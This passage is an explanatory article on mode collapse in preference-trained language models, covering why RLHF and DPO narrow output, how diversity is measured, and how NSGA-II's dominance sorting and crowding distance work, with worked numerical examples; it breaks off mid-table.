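# Can Pareto archives from evolutionary optimisation prevent mode collapse in preference-trained language models?

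## Language models, populations and Pareto fronts: the terms needed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give nearly the same reply each time someone sends them the same open-ended request. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, sent the request "Tell me a joke about coffee" five times and got the same pun about a mugging each time. The opinions models express also vary little. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 models about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action, and drew 20 replies per dilemma from every model. On dilemmas that split a panel of ten people about evenly, more than 91% of a model's replies, on average, recommended the same action. The instructions told the models to commit to one action rather than hedge,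 but did not specify which one.

Researchers use the term mode collapse for this narrowing, in which a trained model concentrates on a few kinds of answer when many would be acceptable. A model that always gives the same answer to a sum has not collapsed, because a sum has only one right answer. Where people's values differ, mode collapse can take the form of preference collapse, in which the model favours majority preferences far beyond their share. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55% of the votes, education and job training 20%, a universal basic income 15% and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. A model that puts 99% of its probability on the minimum wage leaves only 1% for the options that 45% of respondents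 chose.

One proposed remedy comes from evolutionary optimisation, a branch of computer science whose algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions at once and are designed to keep that population varied. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, May 2026) applied such an algorithm to language models. Whether evolving a varied set of models, instead of training one, would cure the repetition depends a good deal on what "varied" means, and the word means different things in evolutionary optimisation and in language-model research.

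### A language model is a distribution over answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each of its N tokens:

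π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and its reply is one draw from that distribution. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to name a US state, California made up 95% of the answers, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. At those rates, five people who ask the same question will all get California about 77% of the time. If the model spread its probability evenly over the fifty states, the chance of five identical answers would be roughly one in six million. California is a good answer in both cases, so nobody can detect the fault in the distribution by inspecting a single reply.

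### Preference training and adapters

Preference training means fine-tuning a model on judgements, by people or by other AI systems, of which answer is better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, RLHF, in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow requests. They collect people's choices between its answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer according to those preferences. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, the version from which preference training started. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs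 of compared answers. Both methods produce a single model, usually with less varied output than before. Earlier fine-tuning on example answers can also make output less varied, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that the training data affect which stage reduces diversity most. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten replies to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model that had ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and seven are versions of the same two jokes.

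Producing many variants of a large model would be expensive if each variant needed its own full set of weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. An adapter avoids this. It is a small set of added weights that changes the behaviour of a base model whose own weights stay frozen. In the common type called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the developer picks certain weight matrices W in the base model and replaces each with

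W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r much smaller than either d or k. Training changes B and A and leaves W alone. Take a square W with 4,096 rows and columns: it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with r = 16 hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) puts the possible reduction in trainable weights at a factor of 10,000. A saving on this scale makes a population of language models affordable. Guo and colleagues work with 32 adapters on a single shared base of seven billion weights, where 32 complete models would have needed over 200 billion. The base together with any one adapter is a full language model, with its own distribution over answers to every prompt.

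### Evolution as a loop

An evolutionary algorithm starts from a population of candidate solutions, often random ones, and repeats a loop of evaluation, selection and variation. Evaluation gives each candidate one or more scores. Selection chooses parents, favouring candidates that scored well. Variation makes new candidates from the parents by mutation (a small random change) or crossover (a mixture of two parents). Each pass through the loop is called a generation.

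When the candidates are adapters, the loop evaluates each one by attaching it to the base model, generating answers to a batch of prompts and scoring them automatically. Mutation adds random noise to the numbers in B and A. Crossover can take a weighted average of two parents' matrices. The loop needs only the scores, whereas neural networks are usually trained with gradients. Gradient training calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect a single overall number, then moves all the weights of one model a short way in the direction that improves that number.

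### Objectives, dominance and the Pareto front

An objective is a number to maximise. Language models often have several, because developers want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and raising one score can lower the other. Suppose three models have the following scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.75 |

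One solution dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. Model A dominates model C because it scores higher in both columns, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is more helpful and B is more harmless. The Pareto front is the set of scores of all solutions that no other solution dominates, here (0.86, 0.76) and (0.72, 0.96). The example is invented, but A and B lie close to the two extremes that Guo and colleagues report among their evolved adapters.

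A developer could instead combine the two objectives in a weighted average. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.81. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, A scores higher, by 0.83 to 0.79. Whoever sets the weights therefore chooses a trade-off before seeing which ones are available. Multi-objective evolutionary algorithms let the developer postpone that choice. NSGA-II, one of the most widely cited, ranks a population by dominance and favours solutions whose scores lie far from those of their neighbours. Many such algorithms also maintain an archive, a store of solutions found during the search, with a fixed rule for what enters and what leaves. A Pareto archive keeps solutions that no other solution in the store dominates, so a person can compare the available trade-offs at the end and pick one.

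### Three things called diversity

A set of language models can be diverse in its scores, in the answers that different models give, or in the answers that each model gives when asked the same question repeatedly. A set can be very diverse in one of these ways and hardly diverse in another.

Spread in scores is how much the objective values vary across a set of models. Models A and B have a large spread, while two models at (0.80, 0.80) and (0.81, 0.80) have hardly any. You can see the spread in a table like the one above without reading any of the models' answers.

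Diversity between models is how much the models in a set differ in their answers to the same prompt. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, the newest from autumn 2026, for one-word answers in 96 categories ("Name a tree. Reply with one word only."), eight times per category. When asked for a cheese, the models usually answered cheddar, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all eight times. Fable 5 and a model that always answers cheddar are diverse as a pair on this prompt, even though each repeats a single answer. Gouda is no more helpful or harmless than cheddar, so the two models can still have the same scores. Models with different scores can also give the same answer to a prompt. Model A might answer a question about picking locks that model B declines, which separates their scores, while both respond to every request for a coffee joke with the same pun.

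Diversity within a model is the variety in its answers when it is sampled repeatedly on the same prompt. Parikh found that DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories. Its successor v3.2, which descends from the same pretrained base, did so in only 7, and when asked for a language it sometimes answered Esperanto or Swahili. A person who uses only one model gets only this kind of variety, however many other models an archive contains.

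Diversity within models and diversity between models are often both low. In Parikh's census, 95% of all answers to the tree question were oak, which is possible only if most models repeat themselves and agree with one another. In an older survey, American undergraduates listed as many trees as they could, and 31% put oak first. The procedures differ, and the students were a narrow group, but the gap is large. On the evenly divided dilemmas of Taubenfeld and colleagues, single replies from ten models of different families still agreed with each other more than 83% of the time.

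In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) named the two effects intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity, and warned that a collection of models with similar training may add little real variety. Their evidence needs some discounting because it rests largely on a computed similarity between texts, with values above 0.8 taken as a sign of convergence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of replies expressing different ideas also score above 0.8, because they answer the same prompt. Concentration also appears without the similarity score. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each compared time to, 80.5% compared it to a river.

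In most of this research, mode collapse means a loss of diversity within a model. A Pareto archive directly manages a different kind of diversity, the spread in scores. Scores can miss a loss of diversity within a model because an objective such as helpfulness is typically an average over individual answers, each scored separately. If ten coffee jokes all deserve 0.8, a model that always returns the first joke averages 0.8, and so does a model that returns each of the ten with equal probability. The two models occupy the same point in the space of scores, so neither dominates the other, and an archive whose rule uses only scores has no basis for favouring the varied one. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward keeps improving during a collapse because each answer, taken alone, is good by the measure in use. An archive could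 in principle manage variety of answers too, but someone would first have to measure that variety and build the measurement into the archive's rule or the objectives.

Evolutionary algorithms maintain diverse populations for two reasons. First, diversity helps the search. Small mutations stay close to the parents, and averaging two similar adapters produces another similar adapter, so a population of near-copies yields more near-copies. If the whole population settles around a mediocre solution, the search may never leave it, whereas a population spread over several regions can continue from another one. Second, diversity gives users a choice. A hospital and a novelist may want different balances of caution and helpfulness, and a set of solutions along the Pareto front can serve both without a new round of training. Neither reason requires any single model to give varied answers. If the hospital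 takes model B from an archive, it gets the caution it wanted, but a patient who asks model B five times for a joke about coffee still gets five samples from the same distribution.

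## Why preference training narrows what a model says

The objective in preference training is often highest for a model that nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so even a perfect training run can end in mode collapse. Raters' judgements and the way training proceeds can narrow the output further. Of these three causes, a better search method helps only with the way training proceeds.

### The objective and its optimum

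In RLHF, a reward model gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training then looks for the language model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the penalty for departing from the reference model, π_ref. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

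With the penalty, the best model has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that nothing does better, solve the formula for r(x, y) and put the result into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part is the same for every model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum lies where π equals π*.

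DPO aims at the same optimum. Solving the formula for r(x, y) expresses an answer's reward in terms of the model's probabilities. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels Z(x), and DPO fits this difference directly to people's choices. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, also describe the two methods as having the same objective.

### From a 60% majority to 98% of the answers

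Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability of choice:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The odds that raters choose A over B are exp(r(A) − r(B)) to 1. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so r(A) − r(B), the difference in reward, is ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

Dividing the optimal probability of A by that of B removes Z(x) and gives the odds between the two answers in the trained model:

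π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference model gives each half the time, and β is 0.1. The odds of A are then exp(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model answers A about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B.

In effect, training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues proved this for both RLHF and DPO. They give the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the power is usually between 10 and 100. With a neutral reference model, A's share of the answers is as follows.

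| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

When the KL penalty's weight is at the low end of its usual range, a 51% majority preference for one response is enough to make the model give that response almost every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also traces a bias to the KL penalty and treats preference collapse as the extreme case of that bias.

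Setting β to 1 would reproduce the raters' split, but developers have good reason to set it lower. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a polite answer to a rude one. With β at 1, the model would be rude in one reply out of twenty. With β at 0.1, it would be rude about once in six trillion replies. The exponent that removes bad answers also removes answers that only a minority prefers, because the formula uses only the reward gap, which can come from a defect or from a difference in taste.

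The odds also depend on the reference model. If it gave B ten times as often as A, the odds of 58 to 1 would fall to 5.8 to 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the exponential term is 1 and the odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Preference training therefore does not tend to restore variety that earlier fine-tuning removed, unless raters prefer the rarer answers.

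These percentages are idealised. Real reward models fit people's choices imperfectly, and developers may stop training well short of the optimum. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards, but with rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale and a neutral reference model, any β below 1 increases the majority's share.

### Narrow targets and missed targets

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common training settings specify a narrow target by construction. They calculate that when two answers differ in reward by 0.1 and β is 0.001, which they describe as a common value, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

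An appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give. Both this and the seemingly opposite result above are correct, because they define collapse differently. Under the appendix's definition, an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ has not been lost, even though no user will ever see it.

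A varied model can score lower on the training objective than a narrow one. In the 60–40 example, if B's reward is zero, a model that matches the raters scores 0.24, while the model that answers A 98% of the time scores 0.34. A better search method, evolutionary or otherwise, would find the second model more reliably. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* states that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". An evolutionary algorithm can avoid this kind of narrowing only if it changes what the search maximises.

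Training can also leave a model narrower than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. At the optimum, the model would have kept the base model's odds between the two numbers. Across many values of β and many random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. Any run that settled on 2 missed the optimum, and those that settled on 1 probably missed it too, by favouring 1 too strongly, unless the base model hardly ever printed 2.

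Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism for overshooting. They study an idealised form of gradient training on reward alone. If p is an answer's current probability and a its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's average reward, then the logarithm of the odds between answers i and j changes at the rate

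p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

For example, a model might give two good answers, each with reward 1, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and bad answers with reward 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so each good answer has an advantage of 0.5. The more likely answer pulls ahead at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, although it is no better, and its lead makes the next update favour it even more. In one test, on a two-dimensional grid with several equally rewarded peaks, a standard algorithm called GRPO put most of its probability on a single peak.

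Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty. This claim is too strong, because the equation leaves out the penalty's pull back towards the reference model. But that pull may be too weak to matter in practice, and some developers omit the penalty. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, has none. Where collapse comes from this feedback, a different search method could help without changing the rewards.

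### What raters reward

The reward itself can favour narrow output. Zhang and colleagues, who collected the coffee jokes, attribute part of mode collapse to typicality bias, which is raters' preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises evidence that raters tend to favour answers with higher probability under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More preference data would not remove the bias, because a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would reproduce it.

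A mild preference for familiar answers can have a large effect. Suppose the reward for each answer includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, and β is the weight of the KL penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The optimal odds between two otherwise equal answers are the reference model's odds raised to the power 1 + α/β. If the reference model produces one coffee joke three times as often as another equally funny one, and α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the optimal trained model produces it 81 times as often.

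Some of this taste is reasonable, because very improbable text is often bad. Replacing people with AI judges would not help much. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews studies in which such judges preferred text they could easily predict, whoever wrote it, and in which a judge of creative writing preferred typical AI style to less predictable human prose.

Disagreement among raters creates a separate problem. A 60–40 split in favour of answer A can arise because two groups want different things, because everyone is nearly indifferent, or because raters make many mistakes. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln 1.5 in all three cases. Giving A nearly all the probability is an improvement if the 40% are mistakes, but it leaves people out if the 40% reflects a group with different values. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences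 about helpfulness and harmlessness, and that researchers attribute much of this to noise. Open-ended prompts seem to produce more genuine disagreement. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements per example and often found the raters divided. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on answers that people rated differently.

When developers pool the choices of people with different criteria, they implicitly rank the answers by Borda count, according to research that Skobelev and colleagues cite. In a Borda count, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers in the order A, C, B and 40 rank them B, C, A. A earns 120 points, C earns 100 and B earns 80. C, everyone's second choice, beats B, even though 40 raters rank B first. Training then widens these gaps, and B loses the most.

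### Ways to measure output diversity

Measurements of diversity usually start with several answers to the same prompt, and the common methods can disagree about the same set of answers.

Self-BLEU measures how much the answers in a set overlap in wording. It compares each answer with the rest using BLEU, a machine-translation score based on shared short word sequences, and averages the results, so a high value means low variety. It does not detect repeated ideas well, since ten paraphrases of one pun share few word sequences. Counts of distinct word sequences have the same weakness. Karouzos and colleagues applied such a count to stories from one version of Olmo 3, and it rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final model, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

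That second measure was embedding distance. A neural network converts each answer into a vector, and the distance between two vectors represents their difference in meaning. The method handles paraphrase, but a shared prompt inflates similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 between different ideas given in response to the same prompt. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody knows what a normal value would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

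A third approach is to count distinct answers. This works well for one-word replies, but for longer text someone has to decide when two answers are the same. A plain count also gives an answer that appears once in a thousand replies the same weight as one that appears in half of them. The effective number of answers corrects for this, so a value of 3 means as much variety as three equally common answers. It still depends on what is counted. The effective number was 6.23 for the metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, but some replies listed several metaphors. Among replies that gave only one, it was 1.86.

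GX-Chen and colleagues used all three kinds of measure on a small chat model before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. Variety of wording rose from 0.41 to 0.50, variety in embeddings fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the average number of distinct answers stayed at about 4. Training could therefore appear to increase, reduce or preserve diversity, depending on the measure.

### Where diversity falls, and by how much

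Jiang and colleagues measured repetition in finished models by drawing 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts based on real users' requests, with settings meant to encourage variety. Across the 25 models they report in detail, 79% of the sets of 50 answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between the answers of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise how such figures are interpreted, but they found a similar average of 0.805 within models when they tested 15 newer ones. Testing finished models cannot show which stage of training caused the repetition.

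Karouzos and colleagues could study each training stage separately because the developers of Olmo 3 released a copy of the model after each one. They compared three lines of training from the same seven-billion-weight base model, drawing 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The Think line learned from worked-out reasoning by two other models, the Instruct line learned from more varied examples, and the RL-Zero line skipped both the examples and DPO. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, measured by embedding distance.

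| Line | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO is the only stage that trains on preferences, since the reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check. Most of the diversity loss came before DPO, when the models learned to imitate examples. The model lines are not fully independent, because Instruct started from Think's first-stage model and regained some diversity. Even so, the figures are evidence against blaming preference training alone.

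Some of the lost variety was of little use to users. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones. When they looked only at correct answers, 83% of the fall in diversity remained in a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained in a programming test. In creative writing, RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% for the other two lines.

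Other experiments suggest that DPO causes more of the narrowing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, all the answers to a question had the same meaning. That figure is hard to interpret because many of these questions have one correct answer, which a good model should give every time.

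Skobelev and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing models with people. They calculated the probability that two independent answers match and divided the model's probability by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, a higher ratio means mode collapse, and a lower one means too much variety. In the 60–40 example, a model that answers A 98% of the time has a ratio of 1.86. They gave questions from three large opinion surveys to four small models that could already follow instructions. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth had a median ratio close to 1.

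On programming problems, the models erred in both directions, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Two models wrote programs that varied more than accepted human solutions did. The test did not require the models' programs to be correct, so some of the extra variety may be mistakes, but the result shows that mode collapse is not universal. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the median came within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. Imitation can match human variety because its optimum is the distribution of the data. If 60% of the examples give answer A, the best imitator gives A 60% of the time. The optimum of preference training is not the distribution of the data, however much data developers collect.

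Narrow training can also make a model worse at giving a different answer when a user asks for one, an ability that Dierking and colleagues call steerability. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, by imitation, RLHF or DPO, and tested them on held-out questions. The models came to choose the trained side by default. As training continued, they also became less likely to follow instructions to choose the other side. Under RLHF and DPO, this decline was worse when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was weaker. The training data were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows the effect of strong pressure but doesn't measure how much steerability deployed models have lost.

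In most failures, the model could no longer identify which action matched the view described in the prompt. Dierking and colleagues took versions of Llama 3.1 whose steerability had dropped almost to zero and briefly trained them to match actions with views. Steerability rose to over 90%, but the models largely kept their one-sided default. A model with a narrow default can therefore still serve people whose views differ from that default, if they say what they want and the model can still follow their instructions.

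## How NSGA-II ranks and spaces a population

Preference training uses a single score to produce one model, while NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II) keeps a whole population and uses several scores to select which members survive. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, designed it to replace NSGA, which could lose good solutions between generations and required users to set in advance how close two solutions must be to count as crowded. NSGA-II needs no such setting and became the standard method in its field. *SPEA2+* (Dang, Opris and Sudholt, 2026) reports that it has around 60,000 citations.

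### One generation, step by step

Each generation starts with N parents and N offspring made from them by crossover and mutation. NSGA-II pools all 2N solutions and keeps N of them as the next parents. Because parents compete with their own offspring, a good solution is not lost just because its offspring are worse. Researchers call this elitism.

NSGA-II first uses non-dominated sorting to divide the pool into layers. The first layer contains the solutions that nothing in the pool dominates. NSGA-II sets them aside, and the solutions that nothing left in the pool dominates form the second layer. It continues until every solution has a layer. To save time, the algorithm compares each pair only once and records how many solutions dominate each one. Solutions with a count of zero form the first layer. When the algorithm sets a layer aside, it lowers the counts of the solutions that layer dominated,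 and those whose counts reach zero form the next layer.

Suppose three parents and three offspring are adapters with the following invented scores, labelled afresh from A to F.

| Adapter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Dominated by | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | none | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | none | 1 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.77 | none | 1 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.90 | none | 1 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.70 | B, C | 2 |
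| F | 0.55 | 0.65 | B, C, D, E | 3 |

Adapter A is the most helpful of the six but also the least harmless, so it dominates none of the others. It still belongs to the first layer because no other adapter matches its helpfulness.

NSGA-II now fills the N places layer by layer. If N were five, A to D would take four places, E would take the fifth and F would be dropped. Here N is three, but the first layer has four members. None of the four dominates another, so NSGA-II cannot use dominance to choose which one to drop.

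The algorithm settles it with crowding distance, which estimates how much empty space surrounds a solution. For each objective, it sorts the layer by score and finds the neighbours just above and just below the solution x. The crowding distance adds up the gaps between those neighbours:

d(x) = Σᵢ [fᵢ(neighbour above x) − fᵢ(neighbour below x)] / [highest fᵢ − lowest fᵢ]

Here fᵢ is the score on objective i, and the highest and lowest scores are those within the layer. Dividing by the range stops an objective with a wide scale from outweighing the others. A solution with the highest or lowest score on any objective has no neighbour on one side, so it gets an infinite distance. When a layer has too many members, NSGA-II removes those with the smallest distances.

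In the example, A and D hold the extreme scores and get infinite distances. Both objectives have a range of 0.30 within the layer. For B, whose neighbours are A and C, the sum is

(0.90 − 0.78)/0.30 + (0.77 − 0.60)/0.30 = 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97

For C, whose neighbours are B and D, it is

(0.80 − 0.60)/0.30 + (0.90 − 0.75)/0.30 = 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.17

B has the smaller distance, so NSGA-II deletes B and keeps A, C and D.

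This calculation doesn't use B's answers. Even if B were the only one of the four adapters that told ten different coffee jokes, it would still be removed, because its two scores lie in a crowded part of the range. Deb and colleagues mention that crowding distance could use the solutions' parameters instead of their scores, which for an adapter are the numbers in its added matrices, but they used the scores in all their own tests.

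The survivors then produce the next offspring. NSGA-II chooses each parent by a binary tournament, in which it draws two survivors at random and takes the one from the better layer. If both come from the same layer, it takes the one with the larger crowding distance. In the example, C loses every tournament against A or D, so the rule favours extreme solutions as parents as well as protecting them from deletion.

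### How well the spacing works with two objectives

Crowding distance is a rough measure even where it works. B's distance depends only on the scores of A and C, not on its own. If B moved to (0.89, 0.61), very close to A, its distance would still be 0.97.

The original algorithm also calculates the distances once and then deletes all surplus solutions together, which can open a gap. Take a layer of six adapters with helpfulness 0, 0.25, 0.45, 0.60, 0.78 and 1, and harmlessness equal to one minus helpfulness. If two must be deleted, the adapters at 0.60 and 0.45 have the smallest distances, and deleting both leaves a helpfulness gap of 0.53 between 0.25 and 0.78. A variant by Kukkonen and Deb deletes one solution at a time and recalculates the distances after each deletion. Once 0.60 has been deleted, the adapter at 0.45 has more room around it, so the variant deletes 0.25 instead and the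 widest gap is only 0.45. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (Zheng, Gao and Doerr, 2024) reports that both experiments and mathematical analysis favour the one-at-a-time version.

Even so, the original rule did well in its first tests. Deb and colleagues compared NSGA-II with two other algorithms on nine artificial two-objective problems, allowing 25,000 evaluations per run. NSGA-II spread its solutions most evenly on all nine and came closest to the true Pareto front on seven.

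One of the nine problems shows that an even spread does not guarantee good solutions. It has about 794 billion local fronts, sets of solutions that small changes cannot improve, and only one of them is the true front. NSGA-II got stuck on one of the others and spread its solutions well along it. A user who saw only the final set would have seen a wide range of trade-offs and could not have told that better ones existed.

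### What dominance alone would miss

Using objective values, as NSGA-II's spacing rule does, can make a search much faster than relying on dominance alone. Dang, Opris and Sudholt show this in *Why Dominance Is Not Enough* (abstract in GECCO's *Conference Program*, 2025) with an artificial problem that has only a few optimal solutions. Almost no solution dominates any other, so dominance gives a search hardly any guidance. They proved that an algorithm which decides by dominance alone needs exponential time on this problem, with high probability, if its mutation and crossover treat zeros and ones alike. NSGA-II and two related algorithms need only quadratic time on average because they also use the objective values.

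The problem was designed to make dominance a poor guide, so the result proves that the extra information can be decisive, but not how often it is. An earlier, simpler problem shows more clearly what the extra information does. Dang, Opris and Sudholt (2024), in *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis*, studied strings of n bits, with the number of ones as one objective and the number of zeros as the other. With 20 bits, a string with 13 ones scores (13, 7). The two exceptions are the string of all zeros, which scores (21, 20), and the string of all ones, which scores (20, 21). These two dominate every other string and make up the whole Pareto front.

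GSEMO, a simple algorithm that theorists often study, discards every dominated solution. Once it finds the string of all ones, it discards everything else. A single mutation must then flip every bit to reach the string of all zeros. With 20 bits, that takes about 10²⁶ attempts on average.

NSGA-II keeps some dominated solutions, because the first layer contains only the one optimal string and the second layer fills the remaining places. Within the second layer, the string with the most zeros has an extreme score and therefore an infinite crowding distance, so it survives by the same rule that protected A and D in the adapter example. Later mutations can then add zeros a few at a time until no ones remain. Dang and colleagues proved that NSGA-II needs on the order of n log n evaluations for a population of fixed size.

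The proof requires the algorithm to reject exact duplicates, a condition that matters for any attempt to keep a population varied. Copies of a solution have equal scores, so none dominates another, and all copies of an optimal string enter the first layer together. Once there are N copies, they fill every place and shut out the second layer, however well spaced it is. *SPEA2+* describes how this happens in any algorithm that has a small population and selects survivors from pooled parents and offspring, and the wait for the missing optimum again becomes astronomically long. Duplicates are easy to reject among bit strings, but two adapters whose weights differ only by slight random noise are not exact duplicates, even though they may give the same answers to every prompt.

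The choice of spacing rule also matters. SPEA2, another evolutionary algorithm, chooses among dominated solutions partly by the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, where k depends on the population size. When mutation creates a cluster of similar strings, they all count as crowded at once, and SPEA2 can delete the entire cluster, including the string that had made the most progress. On 80-bit strings with populations of 25 or fewer, SPEA2 found both optima in under 10% of runs, even without duplicates, while NSGA-II found both in every run.

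### Why three objectives break crowding distance

Crowding distance is more reliable with two objectives than with more, because in a layer where no solution dominates another, a solution that is higher on one objective must be lower on the other. Sorting the four adapters by helpfulness gives A, B, C, D, and sorting by harmlessness gives D, C, B, A. B's neighbours are A and C in both lists, so a small distance means that B lies in a narrow stretch of the front.

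With three or more objectives, the lists need not match. A solution can have different neighbours on different objectives, and those that are close on one may be far away on the others. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) gives an example with four objectives and five solutions, four of which form two pairs of near-identical solutions.

| Solutions | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
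|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 99 and 101 | 101 and 99 | 0 and 0 | 200 and 200 |
| Second pair | 0 and 0 | 200 and 200 | 99 and 101 | 101 and 99 |
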